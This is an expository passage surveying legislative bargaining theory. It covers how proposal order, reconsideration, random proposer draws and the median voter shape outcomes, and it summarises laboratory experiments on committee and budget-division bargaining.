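Suppose three members divide 100 dollars by majority vote. They propose in the order 1, 2, 3, and if all three motions fail, nobody gets anything. Members vote yes when they are indifferent. Backward induction starts from the last round:

1. In round 3, a rejection leaves everyone with nothing. Member 3 proposes to keep all 100 dollars, and the motion passes.
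2. In round 2, a rejection would hand everything to member 3. Member 1 expects nothing from it and sells a vote for nothing, so member 2 keeps all 100 dollars.
3. In round 1, a rejection would hand everything to member 2. Now member 3 expects nothing and votes yes, so member 1 keeps all 100 dollars.

The first proposer pays nothing here, but would have to pay a third of the money for one vote if the proposer were chosen at random in each round. The last turn to propose is worthless because the group never reaches it.

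Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019) prove in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* that the result also holds without a deadline, in every stationary equilibrium of an endless rotation, as long as members discount the future. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the cheapest vote costs a proposer 5% of the budget. Both other members' votes then cost at least 5%. One of these members will not propose next, so that member must expect the next proposer to offer at least 5/0.9, or about 5.6%. The cheapest vote in that round therefore costs at least 5.6%, and in the round after that at least 6.2%. After 29 such steps, a single vote would cost more than the whole budget, which is impossible, so the cheapest vote must cost nothing.

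### How little the members need to know

The general theorem covers any rule that requires *q* of *n* votes, with *q* less than *n*. If the members can always rule out at least *q* people as the next proposer, the first proposer takes everything. With five members and majority rule, ruling out three is enough, even if the other two are equally likely to be next. The members don't need to know anything about the rounds after that.

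Choosing proposers at random therefore does not by itself prevent the first proposer from taking the whole budget. In a group of three, if a committee draws its proposers by lot but announces each name one round early, the first proposer's share rises from two thirds to the whole budget. If the members can rule out only one person as the next proposer, the first proposer's average share is 7/9 when everyone is patient.

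In a large legislature with majority rule and patient members, the share rises slowly at first and then quickly, according to a formula from Ali and colleagues:

| Members whom everyone can rule out as next proposer | First proposer's share |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 45% | 85% |
| 50% or more | 100% |

Majority voting matters as much as predictability. If proposals under a fixed rotation need unanimous consent, the proposer has to give the next proposer a share too, and patient members end up with roughly equal amounts.

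Ali and colleagues show that a mild dislike of inequality does not help patient members in the version with announced proposers. A member who rejects an unequal division faces an equally unequal one in the next round, and might be left out of the majority as well. But if the second proposer could commit to an equal division, the other members would have a reason to reject the first motion. The proposer also has to recognise which members are weak, and Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) investigate this in an experiment.

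Publishing the order of proposers in advance makes a legislature easier to follow, but it also lets the current proposer see which members will accept little in exchange for their votes. Keeping the order secret makes the procedure more open to corruption. A late public draw avoids both problems.

### When the group can replace a motion that has passed

The first turn is so valuable because a proposal that passes is final. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2006) study the opposite case in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*. In their model, a motion that passes becomes the standing decision, which the next member can try to replace, and whatever stands after the last round takes effect.

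Suppose the three members start from a division of 34, 33 and 33 dollars and again propose in the order 1, 2, 3. This time they divide the money in whole dollars and vote yes only if they expect to end up strictly better off.

| Proposers still to come | What happens from 34, 33, 33 | Final division |
|---|---|---|
| Member 3 | Member 3 buys member 2's vote for 34 | 0, 34, 66 |
| Members 2 and 3 | Member 2 can do no better than wait for that offer | 0, 34, 66 |
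| Members 1, 2 and 3 | Member 1 moves 1, 0, 99 | 1, 0, 99 |

In the last row, member 1 starts with 34 dollars and proposes to keep only one. If that motion fails, member 3 will buy member 2's vote and member 1 will get nothing. Members 1 and 3 therefore both gain from the motion. Once it passes, member 2 cannot win over either of them, and member 3 has no reason to change it.

Member 3 does better as one of three proposers than as the only one. The other two proposers' turns let members who expect to lose out anyway side with member 3 against whoever would have been member 3's partner.

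Bernheim and colleagues show that the division of a budget depends heavily on how indifferent members vote. If three or more different members propose and the last two turns go to different people, the last proposer can get anything from half the budget to all of it. If indifferent members follow one consistent rule, the last proposer gets nearly everything in a large group.

### Five members and five projects

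The main theorem avoids ties by replacing the budget with projects. Each project benefits one member, and everyone shares the cost. Suppose the projects of members 1 to 5 cost every member 6, 9, 11, 12 and 13 respectively, and each project is worth 50 to its owner. No project has been approved yet. Member 4 proposes first and member 5 proposes last.

| Member | Nothing | Projects 1, 2 and 5 | Project 5 alone |
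|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22 | −13 |
| 2 | 0 | 22 | −13 |
| 3 | 0 | −28 | −13 |
| 4 | 0 | −28 | −13 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 | 37 |

If no decision is in place in the last round, member 5 needs two partners. Members 1 and 2 have the cheapest projects, so member 5 proposes projects 1, 2 and 5, and members 1, 2 and 5 vote yes. Members 3 and 4 can foresee that this would cost them 28 each, so member 4 proposes project 5 alone in the first round, which costs them 13 each. Members 3, 4 and 5 pass the motion, and member 5 leaves it in place.

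Four of the five members would have preferred never to meet. Requiring member 5 to announce a motion in advance would also have prevented this result. If member 5 had announced project 5 alone, the other four would have voted it down both times. Member 5's power comes from being able to propose one thing if the first motion passes and another if it fails, as with the single setter who chooses each motion after the previous vote.

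The theorem applies to groups of five or more in which any bare majority would gain from approving just its own members' projects, and no project costs too much more than the others. If at least four of five members get to propose, or if the last proposer has also had an earlier turn, the group approves only the last proposer's project, whatever it started with. Shorter sequences usually have the same result. With 101 members, three rounds and costs close enough that any two projects cost more than any one, this result holds for at least 99.5% of possible orders in which nobody proposes twice in a row.

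*Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (2002), an earlier version of the work, gives an example with three members in which the project result fails. Suppose projects 1 and 2 stand, and member 3, who has the most expensive project, proposes last. Members 1 and 2 would both reject any motion that includes project 3. Member 3 can only move to drop project 2, and member 1 would vote for that motion.

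### Why the last word matters less on a line

None of this applies if there is a Condorcet winner. Bernheim and colleagues prove that the Condorcet winner is chosen whenever a majority of the members get a turn to propose, or at least one member who ranks it first does. Once it is proposed, a majority that looks ahead will vote for it and keep it.

In the running example, A, B and C want 1, 4 and 9. Suppose the status quo is 6, A proposes first, C proposes last and B never proposes. If A proposes 2, C can bring the group back to 6. If A proposes 3, C can get 5. A does best by proposing 4, which C cannot change. If the first proposal to pass were final, A could propose 2 instead, because B would expect 6 after a rejection. Reopening therefore moves the outcome from 2 to 4, which is two steps worse for A and better for C, though still short of C's favourite, 9.

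The first proposer has the advantage when decisions are final, and the last proposer has it when they can be reopened. When the options lie on a line, though, the last proposer's advantage disappears once enough members can propose. Bernheim and colleagues report that letting members attach a ban on reconsideration to a motion often transfers power from the last proposer back to the first. If a motion to stop has to be separate, as in Goel and Lee's process, the outcome in their project model can range from no projects to all of them, depending on the starting point.

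### Reopening without a deadline

The last proposer's power depends on there being a last round. Three models remove it in different ways.

In Tasos Kalandrakis's (2004) model, a group divides a budget in every period, and the previous period's division stands if a proposal fails. Members receive their shares each period instead of once at the end. In some stationary equilibria, every proposer eventually takes the whole budget, as Diermeier and Fong (2008) summarise the result in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*. This can last because, if member 1 has everything and member 2 proposes, member 3 gets nothing today whether the motion passes or fails, and faces the same chances tomorrow. Member 3 is therefore indifferent and can vote to give everything to member 2. The money moves to each new proposer in turn, so the extreme inequality within a period can even out over many periods,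 which it cannot do when the group makes only one decision.

David Baron showed in 1996 that when the options lie on a line, the decision again converges to the median over time. With a deadline and enough proposers, the group instead reaches the median in one session.

Diermeier and Fong instead use a single permanent setter, who can keep proposing until satisfied, unless the session ends first. Their three members divide $6 in whole dollars, starting from 1 for the setter, 2 for the second member and 3 for the third. If there is only one vote, the setter proposes 4, 2 and 0, and the second member accepts.

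If the setter is very likely to get another chance, the second member refuses a split of 4, 2 and 0. If that split stood, the setter would next propose 6, 0 and 0, and the third member would vote yes, having nothing left to lose. The second member therefore insists that the third keep at least 2 dollars, and the group settles on 2, 2 and 2.

The second member protects someone else's share purely out of self-interest. With five members and 10 dollars, the same reasoning leads from an initial division of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to a final one of 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0. With only one round of voting, the setter would have obtained 7 dollars instead of 4. In other equilibria, the setter randomises between partners and ends up with almost everything. Diermeier and Fong find that these equilibria disappear if the legislature first has to decide whether to discuss the matter.

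In *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, Anesi and Seidmann (2014) allow several proposers but set no deadline. Each standing decision starts a new round, in which proposers take turns in a fixed order and each gets at least one chance to replace it. If every proposer declines to propose or fails to replace it, that decision is final. Members care only about the final decision, and the worst outcome for them is bargaining that never ends.

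The decisions that survive form what Anesi and Seidmann call a weakly stable set. It has two properties:

- No winning coalition that includes a proposer strictly prefers one decision in the set to another.
- For every decision outside the set, some such coalition likes a decision inside it at least as much.

A Condorcet winner is always the only element of such a set, so the process ends at the median when the options lie on a line. When three members divide a dollar, there are many possible sets. One consists of all divisions that give member 1 exactly 20 cents. Moving between two of these divisions helps either member 2 or member 3, hurts the other, and leaves member 1's share unchanged. If a division gives member 1 more than 20 cents, members 2 and 3 can both gain by returning to the set. If it gives member 1 less, member 1 and the poorer of the other two can both gain by returning.

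Proposal power matters surprisingly little here. In some equilibria, a member who can never propose gets the whole dollar. But the order of proposers within a round can still matter. When two members start with no agreement and must both agree on how to divide a dollar, the one who proposes second in each round gets all of it.

Under this stopping rule, C could not stall Goel and Lee's process when 4 stands. A losing motion would use up C's turn, and 4 would become final once A and B had also taken their turns.

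### One turn each

A group can also try to spread power by limiting how often each person proposes. Duk Gyoo Kim has studied bargaining in which no one proposes twice. In a simple version, each proposer is drawn at random from those who have not yet proposed, the first proposal to pass is final, and the budget is lost if every proposal fails.

A member whose motion fails will never propose again. That member expects nothing from further rounds and will sell a vote for nothing. After a first failure, the other *n* − 1 members therefore expect equal shares of the whole budget. The first proposer has to buy half of their votes, which costs half the budget if members are patient:

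| Members | First proposer's share if anyone can propose again | First proposer's share with one turn each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 50% |
| 101 | 50.5% | 50% |

The limit helps most in small groups, where the first proposer would otherwise have a good chance of proposing again. Later proposers would gain from it, because each failed proposal adds another member who will vote yes without being offered anything. In a group of three, the second proposer could always count on the first proposer's vote and would take everything.

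### Senior members first

Some legislatures let senior members propose first. Richard McKelvey and Raymond Riezman (1992) built a model in which legislators choose such a system and voters keep re-electing incumbents because seniority benefits their district.

It makes a large difference whether seniority still counts after a motion fails. In the earlier two-round example, three patient members had a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of proposing in each round. The table compares this with a version in which only the first draw is unequal and everyone has an equal chance in the second:

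| | First member | Second member | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of proposing first | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Expected share if the same chances apply again | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Expected share if chances are equal after a failure | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

As before, nobody seeks the senior member's vote if seniority lasts. If seniority applies to only one motion, all three members will vote yes for the same offer, and the senior member gets to propose first without being left out of the others' majorities. A senior member may therefore prefer seniority that ends after one motion.

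If everyone also knows the full order in advance, the most senior member takes the whole budget when the first motion to pass is final. If the group can reopen its decisions until a deadline, the advantage goes to the most junior member, who proposes last.

### When the vote decides who is next

Goel and Lee's rule also makes the next proposer predictable, since anyone who can predict a vote knows who will lose it. But members can change who proposes next by changing their votes, which they cannot do under a rotation, a calendar or a seniority list. The main results of both Ali and colleagues and Bernheim and colleagues assume that votes do not affect who proposes next.

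If a passed motion were final, the rule would strongly favor the proposer. In a group of three, a proposer whose motion fails keeps the floor, so the other two can never gain the next turn by rejecting it. If the fallback is nothing, the first proposer could therefore take the whole budget, as a permanent setter could. Ali and colleagues cite a similar result by Debraj Ray for bargaining that requires unanimity, in which the first proposer can take everything if a member who rejects a motion cannot propose next.

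Goel and Lee, however, let the group replace motions that have passed. To compare their rule with the last-proposer result, suppose there are two rounds and proposers always vote for their own motions. Three members again start with 34, 33 and 33 dollars, and member 1 proposes first.

Member 1 can move to take all 100 dollars, expecting the motion to fail. If only member 2 voted for it, member 3 would be outvoted and would propose last, offering member 2 one dollar and keeping 99. Members 2 and 3 each prefer to reject the motion and hope that member 1 will pick them as a partner. After it fails, member 1 also proposes last, buys one vote for 34 dollars and keeps 66. This rule, unlike a fixed rotation, lets a losing proposer keep the last turn.

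The same trick fails on a line. Suppose the current decision is 6, and A goes first and proposes 0, intending to lose. If B and C both reject the motion, A keeps the turn and gets 2 in the last round. If C instead votes for 0, the number furthest from C's ideal point, the motion passes and B, the outvoted member, proposes 4. C prefers 4 to 2, so C votes for 0 and the group ends at 4, the median.

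## Random proposers and a fixed number of pairwise votes

When a group can reopen its decisions until a deadline, a member who is sure of having the last turn can exploit that position. Gersbach and Valkanova's procedure, Voting with Random Proposers, also gives someone the last turn, but nobody knows who it will be until the last round begins. When the alternatives lie on a line, this uncertainty is usually enough to make earlier proposers propose the median.

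### The procedure

1. The group announces the number of rounds, *T*, which is at least two. A status quo stands at the start.
2. In each round, chance draws a proposer, who may name any point on the line.
3. Everyone votes between this motion and the standing decision. The winner stands in the next round.
4. The decision that stands after round *T* takes effect.

Members care only about the final decision, and their loss is the square of its distance from their ideal point. A decision 4 steps away is therefore four times as bad as one 2 steps away, so members dislike gambles.

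The last proposer is in the same position as the setter in a single vote, and can pass anything between the standing decision and its mirror image across the median. In the running example, A, B and C want 1, 4 and 9. If 6 stands before the last round, the final decision is 2, 4 or 6, depending on whether A, B or C proposes. The possible results are the same if 2 stands, because 2 and 6 are equally far from the median.

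Earlier votes therefore determine how much room the last proposer has. If 4 stands, there is none.

### Why an earlier proposer moves the median

Gersbach and Valkanova study a very large electorate, but an example with three members, which is not theirs, is enough to show the incentive. Suppose there are two rounds, the status quo is 6, and each member has a one-in-three chance of proposing in each round. Member A proposes first.

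| First motion, if it passes | Final decision if A, B or C proposes last | A's average squared loss | A's average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 4 or 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 3, 4 or 5 | 9.67 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 4 or 6 | 11.67 | 3 |

If A proposes 3, the decision might end at 3, but C might be the next proposer and shift it to 5. These two changes from 4 are equally large and equally likely, so the average decision is still 4. Proposing 3 only adds risk, so A does better to propose 4. C also does better to propose 4, which gives C a loss of 25, compared with an average loss of 25.67 from proposing 5.

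If losses are equal to distance, A has no reason to avoid the risk, and 3 and 4 tie.

A's caution also depends on who is likely to propose last. If A had a 50% chance of proposing last, and B and C had 25% each, proposing 3 would reduce A's average squared loss to 8.25, and A would prefer it to proposing the median.

The second proposer has to be drawn after the first vote, because announcing it earlier would remove the incentive. If A knew that it would propose in both rounds, it could leave 6 in place and then pass 2, as a permanent setter would. A would do almost as well if it knew that the second proposer had similar views.

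With three rounds, A could safely propose 3 first, because whoever goes second will propose 4. The pressure to compromise comes from the second-to-last round, and additional rounds give the group more chances to adopt the median before that round.

When proposers are drawn at random, two can be enough to reach the median even if neither wants it for its own sake. Bernheim and colleagues' result for a known order does not guarantee this.

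### Who takes the gamble

A proposer whose ideal point is far from the median may have different incentives. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the current policy is 10, and C proposes first. C can pass 9, whose mirror image across the median is −1. Because −1 is off the scale, the last proposer could then pass anything from 0 to 9, so whichever of A, B and C proposes last would get their own ideal point.

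If C proposes 9, the final decision will be 4.33 steps from C's position on average, compared with 5 if C proposes the median, 4. C would therefore propose 9 if its loss equaled this distance. With squared losses, C's average loss is 29.67 if it proposes 9 and 25 if it proposes 4, so it proposes the median.

In a sufficiently skewed electorate, some proposers take the gamble even with squared losses. One of the electorates that Gersbach and Valkanova plot follows a beta distribution with parameters 20 and 2. Put on a scale from 0 to 10, it has a median of about 9.2 and a mean of about 9.1. Suppose 4 stands with two rounds left, and the proposer wants 5:

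- Moving the median gives this proposer a certain squared loss of about 17.8.
- Moving 5 lets the last proposer pass anything from 5 to 10. This gives an average squared loss of about 17.1.

The proposer has little to lose, because the median is already close to the far end of the scale. The few people who want low numbers also pull the average result slightly below the median. In this electorate, about 3% of people want less than 7.7, and only they would ever propose anything other than the median. They can do so only while the standing decision is also below 7.7, because otherwise their own favourite would lose the vote.

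### The two theorems

Gersbach and Valkanova's general model uses a scale from 0 to 1. Let *m* be the median ideal point and μ the mean. Two thresholds, *L* and *U*, separate the extreme members from everyone else. A member with ideal point *x* below *L* would rather enter the last round with *x* standing than have *m* for certain. If *f* is the density of ideal points, this means that *x* is at most 2*m* − 1 and that

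∫ (*v* − *x*)² *f*(*v*) d*v* < (*m* − *x*)², with the integral running from *x* to 1.

*U* is defined symmetrically. An electorate has extreme members of this kind on at most one side. *L* is 0 if *m* is at most ½, and *U* is 1 if *m* is at least ½.

Now suppose a decision at distance *h* from the median stands before the last round, and its mirror image is also on the scale. The final decision, *X*, is the last proposer's ideal point, cut off at *m* − *h* and *m* + *h*. Let *t*(*h*) be the average of *X* − *m*, which measures how far the gamble leans to one side, and let *v*(*h*) be the average of (*X* − *m*)², which measures its spread. For a member who wants *x*, the extra loss from the gamble, compared with having *m* for certain, is

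*v*(*h*) − 2(*x* − *m*)*t*(*h*).

In the table for A, *t* is 0, so only the spread remains. The gamble is attractive only if it leans towards the member enough to offset its spread.

Gersbach and Valkanova state their first two assumptions as integrals over the tails of the distribution. The table gives an equivalent form, in which *H* is the distance from *m* to the nearer end of the scale.

| Assumption | Condition | Meaning |
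|---|---|---|
| 1 | *t*(*H*) ≥ 0 if *m* ≤ ½, and *t*(*H*) ≤ 0 if *m* > ½ | The gamble does not lean towards the nearer end of the scale |
| 2 | *v*(*h*) ≥ 2(*x* − *m*)*t*(*h*) for *x* = *L* and *x* = *U*, at every *h* from 0 to *H* | For everyone from *L* to *U*, the spread outweighs any lean |
| 3 | Variance ≥ *m*² − μ² if *m* ≥ ½, and variance ≥ (1 − *m*)² − (1 − μ)² if *m* < ½ | Even the most extreme member prefers the median |

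Theorem 1 needs the first two assumptions. It gives an optimal motion for every proposer:

- Before the last round, propose your own ideal point if it and the standing decision are both below *L* or both above *U*. Otherwise, propose the median.
- In the last round, propose your own ideal point. If it is too far across the median to win, propose the furthest point in that direction that can win.

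The rule is the same in every round before the last. An extreme proposer's choice in an early round matters only if every later proposer through the second-to-last round is also extreme. Otherwise, one of them proposes the median. The early proposer therefore faces the same comparison as a proposer in the second-to-last round, but the choice is less likely to matter.

Theorem 2 gives the probability that the procedure ends at the median. Under the first two assumptions, the median wins for certain if either the status quo or the first proposer's ideal point lies between *L* and *U*. If the status quo is below *L*, the group can miss the median only if every proposer before the last round is also below *L*. With *F*(*L*) as the share of such people, the probability of ending at the median is

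1 − *F*(*L*)^(*T* − 1).

The formula for a status quo above *U* uses the share of people above *U* instead. In the beta example, the probability is about 97% with two rounds and 99.9% with three.

Since *L* cannot be above the median, at most half the electorate is below *L*. With six rounds, the probability is therefore at least 1 − (½)⁵, or 31/32, which Gersbach and Valkanova report as more than 96.8%. They describe this bound as independent of the distribution, but it relies on Theorem 2, which requires the first two assumptions. With two rounds, the bound is 50%.

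If the third assumption also holds, nobody is extreme enough to gamble, and two rounds always produce the median. To see why, suppose *m* is above ½ and a member wants 0. Proposing the median gives this member a loss of *m*². If 0 is the standing proposal instead, whoever proposes last can pass their own ideal point, and the member's average loss is the variance plus μ². Assumption 3 says that this average loss is at least *m*².

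The condition does not require moderate voters. If ideal points lie evenly between 0 and 10, a member who wants 0 loses 25 by proposing the median and 33.3 on average by gambling. A polarised electorate can meet the condition easily if its two sides are balanced, because gambling is then especially risky. A tightly concentrated electorate has to be nearly symmetric to meet it. If losses grew only in proportion to distance, the condition would hold only when the mean and median were equal.

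### Why sincere votes produce the same winner

Theorem 1 also states that sincere and sophisticated voting produce the same winner in every round if proposers follow the theorem's rule.

If someone proposes the median, it wins under sincere voting because it is the Condorcet winner. Sophisticated voters compare the median with the gamble they would face if it lost. Everyone between *L* and *U* likes the median at least as much as that gamble, and they are a majority.

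If an extreme proposer proposes their own ideal point, the motion and the standing decision are on the same side of the median. The one nearer the median wins. Everyone whose ideal point is at that option or on the median's side of it prefers it to the other option, and also prefers the final decisions it can lead to, and these voters are again a majority.

The individual votes can still differ. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the first vote is between 4 and 6. If everyone votes sincerely, C votes for 6 and loses to A and B. But if 6 won, the final decision would be 2, 4 or 6, with an average squared loss of 27.67 for C. A sophisticated C therefore votes for 4, which gives a squared loss of 25, and 4 wins unanimously.

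C's vote shows that sincere voting is not always in a member's interest here. In an October 2025 version, Gersbach and Valkanova called truthful voting a weakly dominant strategy and the procedure strategy-proof. In the August 2026 version, they drop both claims and state only that the winners are the same.

Austen-Smith (1987) found an earlier equivalence of this kind in *Sophisticated sincerity*. If members choose the agenda themselves and know one another's preferences, sophisticated votes under the amendment procedure look exactly like sincere ones, so a researcher could not tell from the votes whether members were thinking ahead.

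The practical benefit for the group is that voters do not have to work out what will happen in later rounds. Proposers still have to do this, and they also need to know where the median is.

### A possible opponent and a certain reply

Under truthful bargaining, A knows that C will answer a motion of 3 with 4. When proposers are random, A's motion of 3 might succeed, but the risk that C proposes last deters A from proposing it.

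A guaranteed reply leads to the median even if losses equal distance, however the rest of the electorate is distributed. With a random draw, this requires members who dislike risk and a reasonable balance between the two sides. Cho and Duggan's median result relies on patience instead.

Fixing the number of rounds has the advantage over Goel and Lee's stopping rule that C cannot keep the floor and prevent the process from ending. But it leaves no time to correct a mistake. If the first proposer misjudges the median and leaves 6 in place, A can pass 2 in the last round, and neither B nor C can respond.

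### What the model leaves out

Gersbach and Valkanova assume a continuum of voters, an electorate so large that each person is a negligible part of it. Nobody can propose twice, and a motion provides no information about the electorate as a whole. In a finite group, members may not know the exact median, and a proposal or a close vote could reveal something about it. Members might then propose or vote partly to influence what others believe. Gersbach and Valkanova expect the result to hold approximately in large electorates but leave the proof to future work.

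They also assume that everyone knows the distribution of ideal points. If people were uncertain, a cautious proposer would aim for their best estimate of the median, which could change after each vote. The authors think the pressure towards moderation might remain, although reaching the exact median could take more rounds.

The third limit is that the analysis assumes a single dimension. With several issues there may be no Condorcet winner, in which case an early proposer has no unbeatable motion to use as insurance. The authors suggest that random proposers could still settle a majority cycle by chance, but do not analyse the incentives in that case.

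In *Propose or Vote*, Gersbach (2025) studies a related procedure for a finite group on a line. Each member first chooses to make a proposal or to vote, but not both. A lone proposal takes effect automatically. If there are several, two are picked at random and the voters choose between them.

With an odd number of members, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member proposes. In the running example, B proposes 4 and gets it. If A also proposed, C would be the only voter and would choose 4 over anything lower, so A gains nothing by giving up a vote to propose.

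With an even number of members, the procedure can choose an extreme position. Gersbach gives an example with four members whose ideal points are −4, −3, 3 and 4. In one equilibrium, the two outer members propose their own ideal points, the inner two split their votes, and a coin toss decides between −4 and 4. If the member at −4 voted instead of proposing, the proposal of 4 would win automatically.

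Gersbach's remedy is to add an artificial voter when the number of members is even and put all the proposals through a series of pairwise votes. With these changes, the equilibrium in which only the median member proposes is unique. But the proof relies on the result about random proposers and on the assumption that this result also holds for a finite group.

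## What people do in laboratory bargaining

Experimenters test these theories by paying people according to what their group decides. If a member's payment is highest at 4 and falls with every step away from it, that member has a reason to act like B. The experimenter knows everyone's ideal point and can compare the group's decision with the theories' predictions.

### Committees that can propose freely

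In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) ran 65 committees of five people. *Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey, 2014) describes the procedure. The options were points on a blackboard, and each committee started at a point that paid everyone badly. Any member could raise a hand and propose another point, which became the standing decision if a majority voted for it. The meeting ended when a majority voted to adjourn. These rules are close to Goel and Lee's, except that anyone could propose at any time.

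Fifty of the committees had a Condorcet winner. Ten of these chose it exactly, and the others tended to finish near it. In one set of ten committees, the Condorcet winner was at (61, 69) and the average decision was (60, 72). The Condorcet winner predicted decisions better than any of the 15 alternative predictors that Fiorina and Plott considered. Decisions were more scattered when less money was at stake.

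For the other 15 committees, Fiorina and Plott moved one ideal point slightly, so that there was no Condorcet winner. These committees still finished close together, although many people took McKelvey's theorem to mean that such a group could end up anywhere. Feld and colleagues' later work on the yolk helps explain why. A small shift in one ideal point creates only a small yolk, so each vote can move the group only slightly further out. The committees also had no setter trying to lead them away.

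Plott later found the same clustering in groups of 23 to 45 people. But the Condorcet winner does not always prevail. Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller gave small committees a choice in which the Condorcet winner differed from an option that paid everyone reasonably well, and eight of ten committees chose the fairer option. Palfrey notes another possible explanation, by Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein. Members may ignore gains below a certain size, in which case both the fair option and the Condorcet winner are stable.

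Repetition also affects what committees choose. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) used two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences, but had each committee make several decisions. The committees' choices moved away from the Condorcet winner over time. This may be partly because a group that expects to meet again can share gains across decisions.

### How the order of votes changes the result

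Charles Plott and Michael Levine tested how much an agenda can influence a group's choice. In their 1978 experiment, 21 people chose among five options, A to E, through a series of votes. A was the Condorcet winner, so sophisticated voters with full information would have chosen it under every agenda. In one agenda, people first voted between the sets {A, B} and {C, D, E}, then narrowed the winning set in later votes.

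The voters knew only their own payoffs. They could discuss the options but could not say exactly how much each was worth to them. Plott and Levine assumed people used one of three rules of thumb: vote for the set of options that included their favourite, vote against the set that included their least favourite, or vote for the set with the higher average payoff. They estimated how common each rule was in pilot sessions, then designed agendas to produce particular winners.

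According to Palfrey, the predictions were right for all but one agenda. Under that agenda, the group could hold straw votes on the later stages, and it chose A. Levine and Plott had also used the method outside the laboratory, when their flying club asked them to design a procedure for choosing new planes. The club chose the fleet that Levine and Plott wanted, although another option was the Condorcet winner.

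People can learn to look ahead if they face the same votes repeatedly. Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt had groups of nine vote first between A and C, then between the winner and B. Three members of each group ranked the options A, C, B. Their best first vote was for C, because A would lose to B in the second vote. None of the 24 people with this ranking across eight sessions voted for C the first time. But when preferences stayed the same for at least two rounds, every group eventually reached the outcome expected when voters look ahead.

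### A single setter

Eavey and Miller also tested Romer and Rosenthal's model. Their setters moved the decision away from the median and towards their own ideal points, but left the other members with clearly more than the model predicts. Whether a setter could propose once or several times made no difference. Palfrey suggests this may be because free discussion let members haggle before the vote under either rule.

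### Dividing a budget with random proposers

Richard McKelvey ran the first experiment on the Baron–Ferejohn model in 1991. Three people chose among three options, each paying one person the most, another an intermediate amount and the third nothing. Majority preferences among the options formed a cycle. In theory, each proposer should propose their own favourite, and the person offered the intermediate amount should sometimes reject it.

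Members almost never proposed their favourite option when it paid the potential partner very little. They instead proposed their second choice, which was another member's favourite and almost certain to pass, so proposals passed more often than predicted. But when McKelvey added a fourth option that paid everyone equally, groups chose it less than 5% of the time. The proposers wanted to satisfy one partner and showed much less concern for the third member.

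Frechette and colleagues compared the closed and open rules in groups of five dividing $25. Each failed round reduced the money by a fifth. They ran four sessions under each rule, most with 15 elections, and changed the members' identification numbers between elections.

| | Closed rule, predicted | Closed rule, observed | Open rule, predicted | Open rule, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
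| Next-largest share | $4 | $6.62 | $6 | $5.47 |
| Elections decided in the first round | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |
| Proposals that gave two members $2 or less between them | 100% | 65% | 100% | 4% |

The shares are averages from proposals that passed, and the last row covers the final five elections. The closed rule favoured the proposer and reduced delay, as Baron and Ferejohn predicted, but proposers took about half of what the theory allows.

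Under both rules, members rejected every first-round offer below $4 and accepted nearly every offer of $5 or more. They seem to have used $5, one fifth of the budget, as a simple test of a fair share. The theory predicts that members will accept $4 under the closed rule and hold out for $6 under the open rule.

Most proposers under the open rule offered money to three or four of the others. This was sensible because paying only two others left a 50% chance that an excluded member would amend the proposal, and proposers who took this risk did not keep enough for themselves to make it worthwhile. These larger majorities also explain why there was less delay than predicted.

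Under the closed rule, proposers could have earned more by keeping a larger share. Frechette and colleagues estimate that proposing to keep $15 and give two members $5 each would have earned the proposer $13.38 on average, after allowing for rejections. Almost nobody tried this. Proposers who paid only two members kept about $10.37 in the final elections.

A second experiment lasted 25 elections and included a graduate student who secretly followed a plan to make increasingly greedy proposals. In the last three elections, proposers asked for $12.05 on average, compared with $9.22 at the end of the first experiment. The student proposed three times to keep $15 and give two partners $5 each, and the proposal passed each time. But in the three elections where the student offered partners only $4 or $4.50, none of them voted yes. More practice can bring proposers closer to the prediction, but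 they don't reach it because the other members refuse to accept $4.

Palfrey finds a similar pattern across later experiments. Proposers usually get more than their partners but less than predicted, and bare majorities become more common as players gain experience. The size of the proposer's advantage varies, and Daniel Diermeier and Rebecca Morton found none in games with at most five rounds, where members had unequal votes and unequal chances of proposing.

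Unequal votes do not necessarily change the result. In another experiment that Palfrey describes, two parties had five votes each and a third had one, so any two could form a majority. In the Baron–Ferejohn model, all three are equally strong if they are equally likely to propose. Under a rival theory, Gamson's law, partners divide the benefits in proportion to their votes, so a large party would get five sixths and its small partner one sixth. The results were far from this division.

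### When the last division becomes the fallback

Battaglini and Palfrey tested Kalandrakis's model of repeated budget division, in which each new proposer eventually takes almost everything. In their experiment, fewer than 20% of divisions were close to this. More than 60% gave most of the money to two of the three members, and others were roughly equal.

Battaglini and Palfrey attribute much of this to risk aversion. A member who gains less from each extra dollar than from the one before would prefer a steady share to having everything in one period and nothing in the next. Most votes were consistent with self-interest.

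Another version of the experiment had four possible divisions, and the equal split was the Condorcet winner. Once groups had adopted the equal split, they kept it 94% of the time. Starting from an unequal division, they moved to the equal split 38% of the time, although the theory predicts they never would.

### When members know who proposes next

Ali and colleagues' theory predicts that a proposer can take everything if the members know who will propose next. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction with 72 students at Caltech and 195 at the University of California, Irvine. Groups of three divided a fixed prize by majority vote, and the first motion to pass was final. The students played 15 or 20 games in changing groups. The results here come from the second half of each session, when the students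 had gained experience.

The main games had three rounds, randomly chosen proposers and a payoff of zero if no proposal passed. In one version, members learned the next proposer's identity before each vote. In another, they learned only that one particular member would not be next. In a third, they learned nothing about the next proposer in advance.

The prediction for the second version takes three steps:

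1. The last proposer takes everything.
2. In round 2, suppose the proposer cannot be next. The other two each have a 50% chance of taking everything, so one vote costs half the prize. If one of the others cannot be next, that member's vote costs nothing. On average, the second proposer gets 5/6 and each other member gets 1/12.
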